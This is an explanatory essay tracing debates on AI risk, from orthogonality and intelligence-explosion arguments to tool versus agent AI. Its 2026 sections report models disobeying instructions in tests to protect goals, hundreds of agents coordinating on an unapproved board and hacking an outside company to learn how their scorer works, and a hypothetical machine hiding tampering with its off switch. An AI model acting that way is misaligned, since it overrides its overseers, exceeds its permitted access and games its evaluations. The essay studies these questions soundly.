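Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reason alone can make someone good. In a 2010 paper on the intelligence explosion, David Chalmers discussed what this might mean for AI. On a view associated with Immanuel Kant, a fully rational being would recognise moral requirements and act on them, so a machine much more rational than people might also be more moral. On a view associated with David Hume, reason only helps people get what they already want, so a more rational machine would be better at pursuing whatever goal it had.

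Bostrom tried to avoid taking sides by defining intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, which is narrower than what Kant's followers mean by reason. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at making plans. Similarly, a machine might lack whatever faculty is needed to understand morality and still be a superb engineer.

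This defeats the claim that a superintelligence would have to be good, but the machines people actually build might still tend to become morally better as they became more capable. Goertzel thought great intelligence might tend to bring "a sense of connectedness with the universe" that discourages harming others, though he was no more certain of this than of the opposite. A reader of another of Muehlhauser's interviews pointed out that people do not generally fear the very intelligent, or refuse to educate them in case they become a threat. But highly intelligent people also have human brains and grew up among other people, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a machine with neither advantage would act.

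### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

The Singularity Institute had helped fund OpenCog, Goertzel's project to build an AGI, and he had for a time held the title of its director of research. It also thought that work like his might end the world. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) objected to the belief that anyone who built an advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably kill everyone. He wrote the essay after people influenced by the Institute had filled the comments on his blog with similar claims.

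He could find no clear statement of the argument, so he put one together himself in an essay, using four premises. The first was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. The second was that human values are fragile, so an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with roughly human values might quickly lose any respect for them. The third was that an AGI that reached a certain level would be fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly, leaving people little hope of stopping it. The fourth was that this rapid improvement would probably produce a machine that did not respect people's right to exist, unless its designers had proved it friendly beforehand.

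Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from the four premises. He found the first reasonably plausible but doubted the other three. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but disputed how likely this was. He also doubted that anyone could prove a machine safe, because a mathematical proof applies to a real machine only if its assumptions about the world are right, and nobody had turned everyday ideas of safety into a precise mathematical goal.

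Much of this criticism was fair. When Goertzel repeated in 2012 that the Institute had never written out its case, Muehlhauser said he had the same complaint. He was by then writing introductory papers to fill the gap. One of them, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), begins with the claim that a self-improving AI whose goals differ from ours "could be disastrous" if people could not stop it. This claim is weaker than the idea Goertzel attacked, and easier to defend. Bostrom's paper, published the same year, was the clearest statement so far, though it too dealt with what might happen. Goertzel had named Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea.

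Goertzel was not persuaded by Bostrom's paper. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he asked who cares what is possible "in principle". He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" that, in the real world, different levels of intelligence will tend to go with different kinds of goal. He thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would want to cover the cosmos with images of Mickey Mouse. Bostrom's second thesis was that staying on and gaining resources are useful for a wide range of goals. Goertzel noted that even if this is true, it doesn't show that the particular machines people build will try to do either, since careful engineers might design machines that don't.

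Muehlhauser asked why a machine would ever decide that its own goal was stupid, since giving it up would be a failure by that goal's own standard. Goertzel's best answer was that pursuing an explicit goal takes a lot of computation. A real machine has limited resources, so it would rely partly on processes that its goal does not control, and these might cause the goal to drift. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. Even if he was right, a machine could drift away from a good goal as easily as from a stupid one.

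Another objection, from readers, was that a project with a silly goal would not attract money, so companies offering useful services would overtake it. This is a good reason not to expect anyone to build a paperclip maximiser on purpose. But a machine built to make money or win wars would easily find backers, and it could be dangerous for the reasons Omohundro gave.

One commenter suggested that the Institute should stop defending the orthogonality thesis. The commenter wrote that nobody knew which goals go with great power, so anyone who claimed that great power brings good goals had to show it. That is a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, but it also counts against the Scary Idea, because nobody can be confident that a powerful machine would kill everyone without knowing which goals it would have.

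Goertzel wanted to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study how they behaved before deciding what to do next. He was more worried that cruel people would misuse these early systems than that the systems would run out of control. He also thought people would die if AGI were delayed, because it could help cure diseases. His plan would fail if an early system improved too quickly for people to learn from it and respond.

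### Could people bring a machine up well?

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, raised a different objection in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, April 2012). He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. He argued that a machine that adapts will form new goals from its experience, and that these may not follow from the goals its designers gave it, so a carefully designed goal can't guarantee safety. In his view, the main way to make an AGI safer is to educate it by controlling its experience, especially early on. He said no AI design could be safe, just as nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals.

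Wang concluded that it made no sense to slow down research on building AGI while others worked on safety, because people could not learn how to educate an AGI until they knew how one worked. Muehlhauser asked whether he would apply the same reasoning to research that made bird flu deadlier. Wang did not address the comparison, but replied that nobody had good enough evidence to ask other researchers to slow down.

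Muehlhauser agreed that a machine's instrumental goals would change with experience. But he thought an advanced AGI would protect its final goals, for the reason Omohundro and Bostrom had given. If its only final goal was to finish the video game *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes, people could be fairly sure it would do so, whatever it learned.

This reply assumes that the machine keeps a final goal separate from the rest of its thinking, which Wang denied. Bostrom acknowledged that people often let their values drift and sometimes choose to change them, which gives Wang some support. For example, someone who does not care much for children may decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to love it. If an AGI resembled people in this way, it might have no fixed final goal to defend.

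Wang's view is not very reassuring, however. One reader commented that if building an AGI is like raising a child, it sounds like a bad idea, because children regularly grow up to be awful people. Another replied that, on average, they grow up to be average people, and that an AI as good as the average person would be enough. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with vastly superhuman power. Some mistakes in raising a child are tolerable because no child grows up able to overpower everyone else. Wang himself said that even a machine with the right goals could do damage through ignorance in a situation it had not seen before.

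### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

The language models of 2025 and 2026 were closer to Wang's picture than to Omohundro's chess robot. They had no final goal written into their code, and they learned a lot about human values, first from text and then from further training to give the kinds of answers people wanted. A good model could explain why a galaxy full of tiny smiley faces would not make people happy.

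People disagree about whether this refutes the argument of 2012. Those who think it does can point to Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, who told Wang that people could not tell an AGI to do what humans want partly because they did not know what humans want. A model that has learned from millions of examples what people approve of makes that problem look much easier than he suggested. It also supports Hibbard's belief that machines could learn such things from examples.

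Defenders of the argument reply that knowing what people value is different from valuing it. The machine in Yudkowsky's example might understand human happiness perfectly and still make smiley faces. Muehlhauser had also told Wang that the most promising approach was to build a machine that learned human values, so he did not think learning them was impossible.

The models have weakened the claim that human values are too complicated for a machine to learn, but not the claim that a machine could learn them and pursue something else. Their behaviour is also evidence, because most of the time they use what they have learned about people to help them, and Claude's refusals of some government requests show that training can affect what a model does as well as what it knows. The remaining question, which nobody could test on the systems of 2026, is whether training still works when a model is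 much more capable than its trainers and can detect when they are watching.

On the other side, models in tests have sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect a goal, as Omohundro predicted, even though their makers had not asked for this. But the testers often designed the situation so that the model's goal and its instructions would conflict, so the results are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they will do it. The models' training data also included many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so they may have been imitating a familiar character. That would make the tests weaker evidence for Omohundro's reasoning, though the models would still have resisted their instructions.

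The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, was not staged in this way. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how their test's scorer worked. Early reports had said that they wanted to steal the test's answers. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

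According to METR, the agents attacked a company unrelated to their assigned task because doing so might help them learn about their scores. Information about the scorer is useful for almost any test, so this looks like an instrumental goal in Bostrom's sense. It also resembles Omohundro's example of the robot with its record of games won, although wanting to know how a score works is different from wanting to falsify it. The number of agents also matters, because Dyer's factory was frightening only if many machines disobeyed together, and here several hundred did.

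A sceptic can fairly answer that OpenAI had set these agents to work on hacking, so it is not very surprising that they hacked something. METR's finding about their motive does not suggest that they were trying to stay switched on or gain power for its own sake. About 500 of the agents did not join in. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can do serious harm in pursuit of a narrow aim without anyone telling them to, but much weaker evidence that they have lasting goals that would bring them into conflict with all of humanity.

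More encouragingly, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported the same month, August 2026, that automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research) had reduced ten alignment failures, cases in which a model behaves in ways its makers do not want. The result supports Goertzel's plan of studying early systems and correcting them, and it suggests that correction could speed up as AI improves. But researchers can show that they have reduced a failure only if they can measure it. The machine that leaves its off switch alone because it has a 20% chance of getting caught would give researchers no failure to measure, and training that punished tampering might only teach it to be more careful.

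## Could AI improve itself faster than people could respond?

Researchers can correct a dangerous fault only if they find it before a more capable machine with the same fault is running. Goertzel's plan to study artificial toddlers first depends on this, as does the novelist Daniel Wilson's remark that progress in small steps leaves time to deal with surprises. If machines took ten years to go from the level of a competent programmer to far beyond any human, people would have many chances to catch one that cheated on its tests or guarded its off switch, including while it was still too weak to do much harm. They might have no chance to do so if the same progress took ten days.

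A rapid rise in AI's abilities would be dangerous because it would leave people relying on whatever they had got right beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a later paper from the Oxford research group Forethought, therefore lists work to start early, since governments often take years over it. Examples include designing institutions for new areas of government and testing AI tools for negotiation and decision-making. Speed would not kill anyone by itself, and a machine with good aims might cure diseases sooner if it improved quickly.

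### Good's argument

In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". I. J. Good gave the best-known explanation of why this would happen quickly. Muehlhauser (2012) found in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, that Good had described this explanation by 1959, six years before the paper that made it famous.

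Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so his ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any person and could start a series of machines, each better at design than the last.

This argument has a gap, because even the best designer may be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers filled the gap by pointing out that people would have built the first such machine. If people can design something that good, a better designer should be able to improve on it.

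A harder gap to fill is that Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but no single person builds an advanced computer. A machine that outthinks each of its thousand engineers may not outthink all of them working together for ten years and drawing on everything their predecessors published. The argument therefore works only if a machine, or many copies of one, can outperform a whole research community.

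In his summary of the paper, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a guess that looked much better after the ImageNet contest of 2012. According to passages collected by organism.earth, he thought electronic parts might be about a million times faster than the brain, though the machine would still need to do a great many things at once. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since other machines would design them.

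The pace of improvement also depends on which abilities the first machine has. In IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, from 2011, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel pointed out that a machine clever enough to run a household might be useless in an AI laboratory. Until some machine could do the research itself, progress would still depend on how fast and how deeply humans could think. An AGI could therefore exist for years without setting off an intelligence explosion. Chalmers noted that a program well below human level overall could also, at least in principle, set off an explosion if it happened to be good at improving itself.

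### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the argument into a list of premises so that opponents could say exactly which one they rejected. He called a machine at least as intelligent as an average human *AI*, and one more intelligent than the most intelligent human *AI+*. His third term, *AI++*, is another name for superintelligence. He suggested that it should be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

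1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

In all three premises, Chalmers assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop, gets in the way. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades. He thought "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps, but his official argument does not need it. Someone could accept every premise and still expect people to have thirty years to respond.

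He gave two reasons for the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, ought to be able to do it faster.

The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Parents create human-level intelligence by having children, but they have no obvious way to make the next child much more intelligent. Brain simulation has a similar limit, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But people can usually improve programs and learning procedures. Chalmers expected AI to come from a method that people could improve, or from one that would soon lead to such a method.

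The third premise rests on what Chalmers called a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the "most crucial assumption" in the argument and said that perhaps the most promising objection is that the thesis could fail.

If every machine were 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, the 49th generation would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers also considered diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the total gain would never pass about 21%. Both sequences begin with a 10% improvement, so nobody could tell from the first machine alone which one was under way.

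Chalmers thought the gains were more likely to grow than shrink. He argued that even among humans, a fairly small difference in design ability can have large effects. Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This is good evidence that a little more ability can produce much better results, but weaker evidence for the proportionality thesis, because Turing did not design a mind more capable than his own, and he built on the work of many other mathematicians and engineers.

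The thesis got surprisingly little attention. Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries on his paper in *The Singularity: A Reply*, and expressed "a mild disappointment" that none had focused on the thesis.

Chalmers identified other ways an intelligence explosion might fail. The ability that improves itself might not be one people have much reason to fear. For example, a machine could become superb at writing programs without getting any better at persuading people or running a war. He suspected that enough abilities would improve together to make the result important, but he regarded this as an open question.

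He thought the most likely obstacle was that somebody would choose not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they mostly agreed that the United States would not block the research, because a foreign power might then get there first. The machines themselves might refuse. If Omohundro and Bostrom were right that a capable machine protects its goal, it would hesitate to build a more powerful successor until it was sure that the successor shared that goal, which is the same problem its own builders faced.

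### The advantages of software

A machine could do research faster than a person without being cleverer. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute listed several reasons in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). A human brain has to fit inside a skull, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse and its owners can add to it. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 75 metres a second, while electronic signals travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Neurons also fire slowly, so a brain can complete only a short chain of steps in the time it takes to recognise a face.

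Copying may be AI's largest advantage. It takes about 25 years to raise and train a scientist, and the next one has to start from nothing. Once a program can do a scientist's job, its owners can run a second copy as soon as they have another computer. They can also try a hundred changes to the program and keep only those that make it better at mathematics, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Copies could share a single goal, so they might cooperate without the rivalries of a human team.

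These advantages are real, but they do not simply multiply. A thousand copies of one program have the same blind spots and may all get stuck on the same problem. Faster thinking also does not shorten the time spent waiting for experiments to run. If a year-long project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting, an infinitely fast thinker would still need more than five weeks to finish it. The project would go ten times as fast, which is a huge improvement but far less than a million times.

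Yudkowsky ignored this limit in an early version of the argument, written in 1996 and quoted by Chalmers. He assumed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and that human-level machines take over the work. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, in which speed would double infinitely many times. The laws of physics rule that out, as Chalmers noted, and the time needed to build chip factories would slow progress long before physical limits did. Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete.

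### One project or a whole economy?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, agreed that machines might speed up progress enormously, but he doubted that any one machine would race ahead of all the others. He and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for.

Yudkowsky thought that a small team might find the right design and that its AI could then improve itself from modest ability to overwhelming power, perhaps in weeks or even hours, while the rest of the world carried on as usual. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. For weeks each new layer made little difference, until one more allowed the reaction to sustain itself. He thought AI research might have a similar threshold, where programs would be unimpressive until one could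 improve itself explosively. However, the physicists had calculated roughly where their threshold lay and had control rods ready, while nobody had a comparable calculation for AI.

Hanson based his case on economic history. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every thousand years after the spread of farming and about every fifteen years after the industrial revolution. He thought machine intelligence could bring another jump of that size, after which the economy might double in a month or so. But neither earlier jump gave a single village or factory control of the world. Growth came from many innovations, most of them small, and people traded, copied or stole the good ones. He expected AI to develop the same way, with many firms contributing parts.

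One of Robin Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools, which was self-improvement of a sort. The tools were excellent and other people adopted them, but Engelbart's laboratory never outgrew the rest of the computer industry. Yudkowsky answered that better tools had not changed the brains of Engelbart's team, whereas an AI that rewrote its own design would be improving its ability to make further improvements.

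He also pointed to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three or four times as large and have a broadly similar structure, yet only humans have travelled to the Moon. If a modest change in design achieved that, further changes might achieve much more. But no human could build a rocket alone, without language and thousands of years of other people's discoveries. Yudkowsky took this problem seriously, and *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his outline of a later paper, includes the question of how much of the gap comes from individual intelligence and how much from the ability to accumulate knowledge. The comparison supports Hanson's side more if accumulated knowledge explains more of the gap.

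Later developments gave each of them some support. By 2026 several companies were selling models of broadly similar ability and quickly copying one another's ideas, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a lone AI in a basement. But Hanson had expected progress to depend on assembling much separate knowledge and many specialised parts, whereas a single general training method taught one model to translate, write programs and pass law exams.

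The disagreement matters for human survival because it affects who could stop a dangerous machine. If there were many machines of similar strength, with rival owners, some of them could help detect and contain one that misbehaved, but that help would not exist if one machine were far ahead. Change would still be fast in Hanson's scenario. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year, and no parliament could keep its laws up to date. His objection is therefore a stronger argument against a takeover by a single project than against people losing track of events.

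### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the predicted speed of progress in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which MIT Technology Review published in October 2011. They were responding to Ray Kurzweil, who had argued from the exponential growth of computing that the twenty-first century would see 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

*The Singularity Isn't Near* argued that faster chips would not be enough, because somebody also had to write the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* divides this part of the argument into three possibilities: scientists could come to understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. A passage in *Existential risk from AI*, a collection of excerpts, says that understanding the brain on Kurzweil's schedule would require "a massive acceleration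 of our scientific progress".

Allen and Greaves expected the opposite. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Allen and Greaves called this the *complexity brake*. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes at length a passage in which they contrasted the brain with a computer and its billions of identical transistors. They thought evolution had shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, so scientists would have to work out the structures one by one. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their observation that the more closely researchers looked at neurons, the more variation they found.

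Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relayed Allen and Greaves's example of a bird. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, which also requires knowing how the parts work together. A map of every neuron would similarly leave out what the neurons do.

Kurzweil (2011) replied on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds*, first complaining that Allen appeared not to have read his book. He then argued that the brain could not be as intricate as Allen and Greaves believed, because the instructions for building it have to fit in the human genome. He estimated that the genome could be compressed to about 50 million bytes, and that only about half of that concerned the brain. A design that short must reuse the same patterns many times, so scientists would not have to study each structure separately.

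The point about repetition is good, but a short description can still be hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet after centuries of study nobody knows whether White can always force a win. The genome is also an incomplete description, because it works only inside a living cell and the resulting brain needs years of experience before it can do much.

Kurzweil also denied that software progressed slowly. He cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of some 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. But the example concerns one well-defined kind of mathematical problem on which researchers could measure every gain. It does not show that understanding of minds was advancing at anything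 like that rate.

AI soon advanced without an explanation of how the brain works, a possibility that neither side had emphasised. AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012 before anyone had worked out how the brain recognises objects, and the language models that followed did not depend on a breakthrough in neuroscience either. That weakens the complexity brake as an argument about brains, but engineers may face a brake of their own. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the doubling of chip density required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving exponentially only because the research effort grew too.

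The writer Ramez Naam applied the same thought to self-improvement, in posts discussed by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, since the square root of two is about 1.4, which is 70% of two.

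However, the calculation leaves out the fact that the team, with an intelligence of one, managed to build a machine with an intelligence of two, so the work cannot be quite that hard. Given as much time as the team had, the machine can handle twice the difficulty because it has twice the ability. It can therefore build a successor with an intelligence of about 2.8, an improvement of 41%. The next generation reaches about 3.4, and the series levels off at four. Naam's conclusion that there is no explosion still holds, but people would have to live with machines four times as intelligent as the original team.

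### A simple growth model

One equation can represent most of these positions:

dI/dt = kI^a

Here *I* is the machine's ability and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant *k* sets the general pace, and *a* measures how strongly ability affects that rate. If *a* is 0, better machines improve no faster than worse ones. If *a* is 1, doubling the ability doubles the rate, so ability grows by a constant percentage, like savings at compound interest. Between 0 and 1, each gain speeds up later progress, but the percentage falls over time, roughly as the complexity brake would imply. Above 1, the percentage keeps rising, which produces an intelligence explosion.

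If ability starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 a year, the results are as follows.

| Years | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no limit |

After two years, the highest figure is only about 3% above the lowest, and nobody in 2012 could measure a machine's general ability to within 3%. Even after five years, halfway to the explosion, someone who believed in the brake could attribute the difference to a few good years. Yudkowsky and Allen could therefore each have found the same record of progress consistent with what he already thought.

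The last column also shows why a fixed delay becomes more dangerous over time. If governments need a year to notice a change and act, ability rises from 2 to 2.5 during a response in the sixth year and from 5 to 10 during one in the ninth, and a response begun in the tenth year comes too late.

The model is only an illustration. No real machine can reach infinite ability, because it would run short of electricity, chips or things left to discover. The feedback might be strong for a while and then fade. The equation also has no separate term for people, who do nearly all the research until machines take over, so progress in the early years may be better evidence about human effort than about *a*. Ability also has no agreed unit, and as Chalmers acknowledged, a measure on which intelligence explodes can almost always be rescaled into one on which it does not.

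Researchers have since tried to establish how strong the feedback might be. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the hypothesis relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had overcome the reasons for doubt. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that if AI came to do all AI research, the feedback could outweigh the diminishing returns.

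The disagreement is about whether research capacity would grow faster than the difficulty of making further improvements. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, they will finish it in the same time. If it takes only 1.5 times as much work, they will need three-quarters of the time, and progress will accelerate. If it takes three times as much, they will need 1.5 times as long, and progress will slow down. Past evidence can help estimate how much harder each doubling gets, but it comes from human researchers whose numbers and supply of chips were growing, so it is less informative about automated researchers who have to share a fixed stock of chips with their own experiments.

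### AI research by AI in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were doing some of this research. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. Outsiders cannot easily check what counted as leading, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Even if Claude does 26% of the work, research does not necessarily speed up by a similar amount. If Claude did its share instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the time, making research about 35% faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people spend much of the time they save checking its work.

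Anthropic's other evidence fits a modest effect. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. This finding is also self-reported, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in seeming both ahead and safe. Its figures could therefore be biased in either direction, though the two findings are consistent with each other.

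The economist Tom Cunningham and others judged in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. Feedback sustains itself when each improvement in AI leads to another at least as large without extra people, chips or money, much as the Chicago reactor kept going once it had enough layers. The AI companies were adding people, chips and money, so some of their rapid progress would have happened without feedback. To separate the causes, researchers would need to know how quickly a laboratory improved its models with the same staff and supply of chips, and no leading company had kept both constant for long enough.

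## Could AI be built to advise and never to act?

An AI might do little harm, however quickly it improved, if it could only give advice and a person had to act on it. This was the second objection in Holden Karnofsky's May 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. He thought the Institute had neglected the difference between a *tool AI*, which works out options and displays them, and an *agent AI*, which chooses actions and carries them out. A Less Wrong member reposted the objection as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* so that readers could discuss it separately.

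### Google Maps as a model

Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. It scores several routes between two places by such things as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program plans routes far better than Karnofsky could, but a route's score doesn't depend on whether the driver follows it, so tricking the driver wouldn't raise the score.

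He thought an AGI could work the same way, and he described the difference with two short lists of instructions. In these lists, *P* is whatever the user wants more of, and *D* is the data the program already has.

| Step | Tool AI | Agent AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use *D* to calculate which action would maximise *P* | Use *D* to calculate which action would maximise *P* |
| 2 | Show the user that action, its likely results and other actions that score well | Carry out the action |

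Programmers who can write step 1 separately can attach either version of step 2. The tool's instructions don't include making *P* as large as possible in the real world, so Karnofsky called it a category error to say the tool "wants" something. It might misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. The argument about Omohundro's chess robot would not apply to such a program, and Karnofsky complained that Omohundro had simply defined AI as a system with goals that it tries to achieve by acting.

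Karnofsky also thought the tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". Nearly all the software he knew of could run as a tool, including Google Search, Siri and Watson, and such programs kept surpassing people in new fields. He suspected, with less confidence, that any intelligence has to list possible actions and score them before it carries one out, so programmers could naturally leave out the final step. People could then inspect the machine's reasoning, test its advice and even ask it how to build a safe agent.

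Karnofsky answered two technical objections. The first was that a machine may need more data to score its options, and collecting data is an action. He replied that the tool would work with the data it had and, if more would help, explain what to collect and why. The second was that a machine able to improve itself would inevitably become an agent. He thought programmers could stop the self-improvement after a set number of rounds and keep the result as a better tool.

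Other researchers had proposed confining an AI that had goals, for example by cutting it off from the outside world. Karnofsky said that his tool would not need to be confined because it would have no motives.

### Tallinn's master program

A year earlier, Karnofsky had tried out the idea on Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder. Their exchange, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, began with a phone call and continued by email for six weeks. Dario Amodei, later chief executive of Anthropic, was also on the call.

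Karnofsky sketched an advice-only AI as a few lines of code. The program would turn the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes, predict the outcome of each possible action, and report the action with the highest score. Tallinn replied that someone could add a trivial "master" program that kept querying the tool and acting on its answers. He imagined one that repeatedly asked what data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. The tool would still only answer questions, but the two programs together would be a lethal agent.

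Karnofsky accepted that adding such a loop would probably be easy, but he doubted that sensible people would do it. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Google was already testing self-driving cars, which weakened his example.

He was more worried about the person asking the questions. He wrote that such a tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. A greedy owner could ask it to design superweapons and then use them to take over the world, without ever letting the AI act. So even if Karnofsky was right, a tool AI would remove only the danger from a machine's own aims, and a murderous user could still ask it how to kill everyone.

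Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's position as a belief that the first AGI would be a tool, that its calculations would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to make another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the chance of all three being true at less than 10%. Karnofsky said the summary was not exactly his view but might be close enough for the moment. Tallinn was making the same objection to Karnofsky's position that Karnofsky often made to the Institute's scenario, which was that it needed too many steps.

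Amodei thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. He also said that a company such as Google or Facebook might produce insights within a few years that changed how people saw intelligent systems, and the rise of deep learning soon made that seem like a good guess.

### Yudkowsky's four missing parts

In June 2012, Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the tool sounded simple only because Karnofsky had described it in English. Its builders would need parts that could understand what the user wanted, predict the results of actions, find good plans and explain them. He called these parts "magical", meaning that nobody had yet said how they would work. An agent would need much the same parts, so he thought the same specialists would have to work on both.

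Finding a good plan can be hard even when the result of each step is easy to predict. Google Maps does not compare every possible route, because there are too many. A computer can calculate what any turn of a Rubik's Cube will do, but according to Yudkowsky it took researchers about 30 years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A machine that planned better than people would have to invent its own methods of this kind. Its advice would then depend on how it searched as well as on what the user had asked for.

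Yudkowsky doubted that people could check an AI's advice. If a machine predicted that a DNA sequence would produce a protein that cured cancer, scientists might be unable to confirm even how the protein would fold. But they could make some of the protein and test it. No one can first test a plan for reorganising the world economy in a laboratory, so his warning is strongest for the largest plans, which are also the most likely to affect human survival. One reader of Karnofsky's objection made the point with a joke in which a user asks for peace on earth, the tool tells him to press Enter, and two years later the only sound is crickets, implying that everyone is dead.

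Designers might require the machine to give only advice that people understand, but it would then have to consider how people will react. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that he will soon die, that nothing can prevent it, and that its report is 99.999% reliable. He despairs and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

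Suppose the best real treatment costs $10,000 and works nine times out of ten. If the machine scores its answers by price and by the chance that the disease disappears, the discouraging report scores better on both. Rewarding accurate predictions doesn't help, because the report's prediction is self-fulfilling. If the score depends on a good outcome instead, the machine may tell a useful lie, and if it depends on the patient's happiness, the machine may persuade him to take drugs.

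Karnofsky could fairly object that this machine was not the tool he had proposed. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's article, he specified that a fixed procedure would display the results, without choosing words for their effect on the reader. Such a tool would score treatments, and it would never score a discouraging report as one of them.

Yudkowsky answered that a fixed procedure would struggle to explain a superhuman plan. Every action has countless consequences, so an explanation can mention only some of them, and selecting them well requires a model of what people care about. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which would destroy her music collection. A machine whose model didn't include the value of music might leave that out. Karnofsky was more convincing about the disease, but Yudkowsky was right that explaining a plan was a much harder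 problem than drawing a route on a map.

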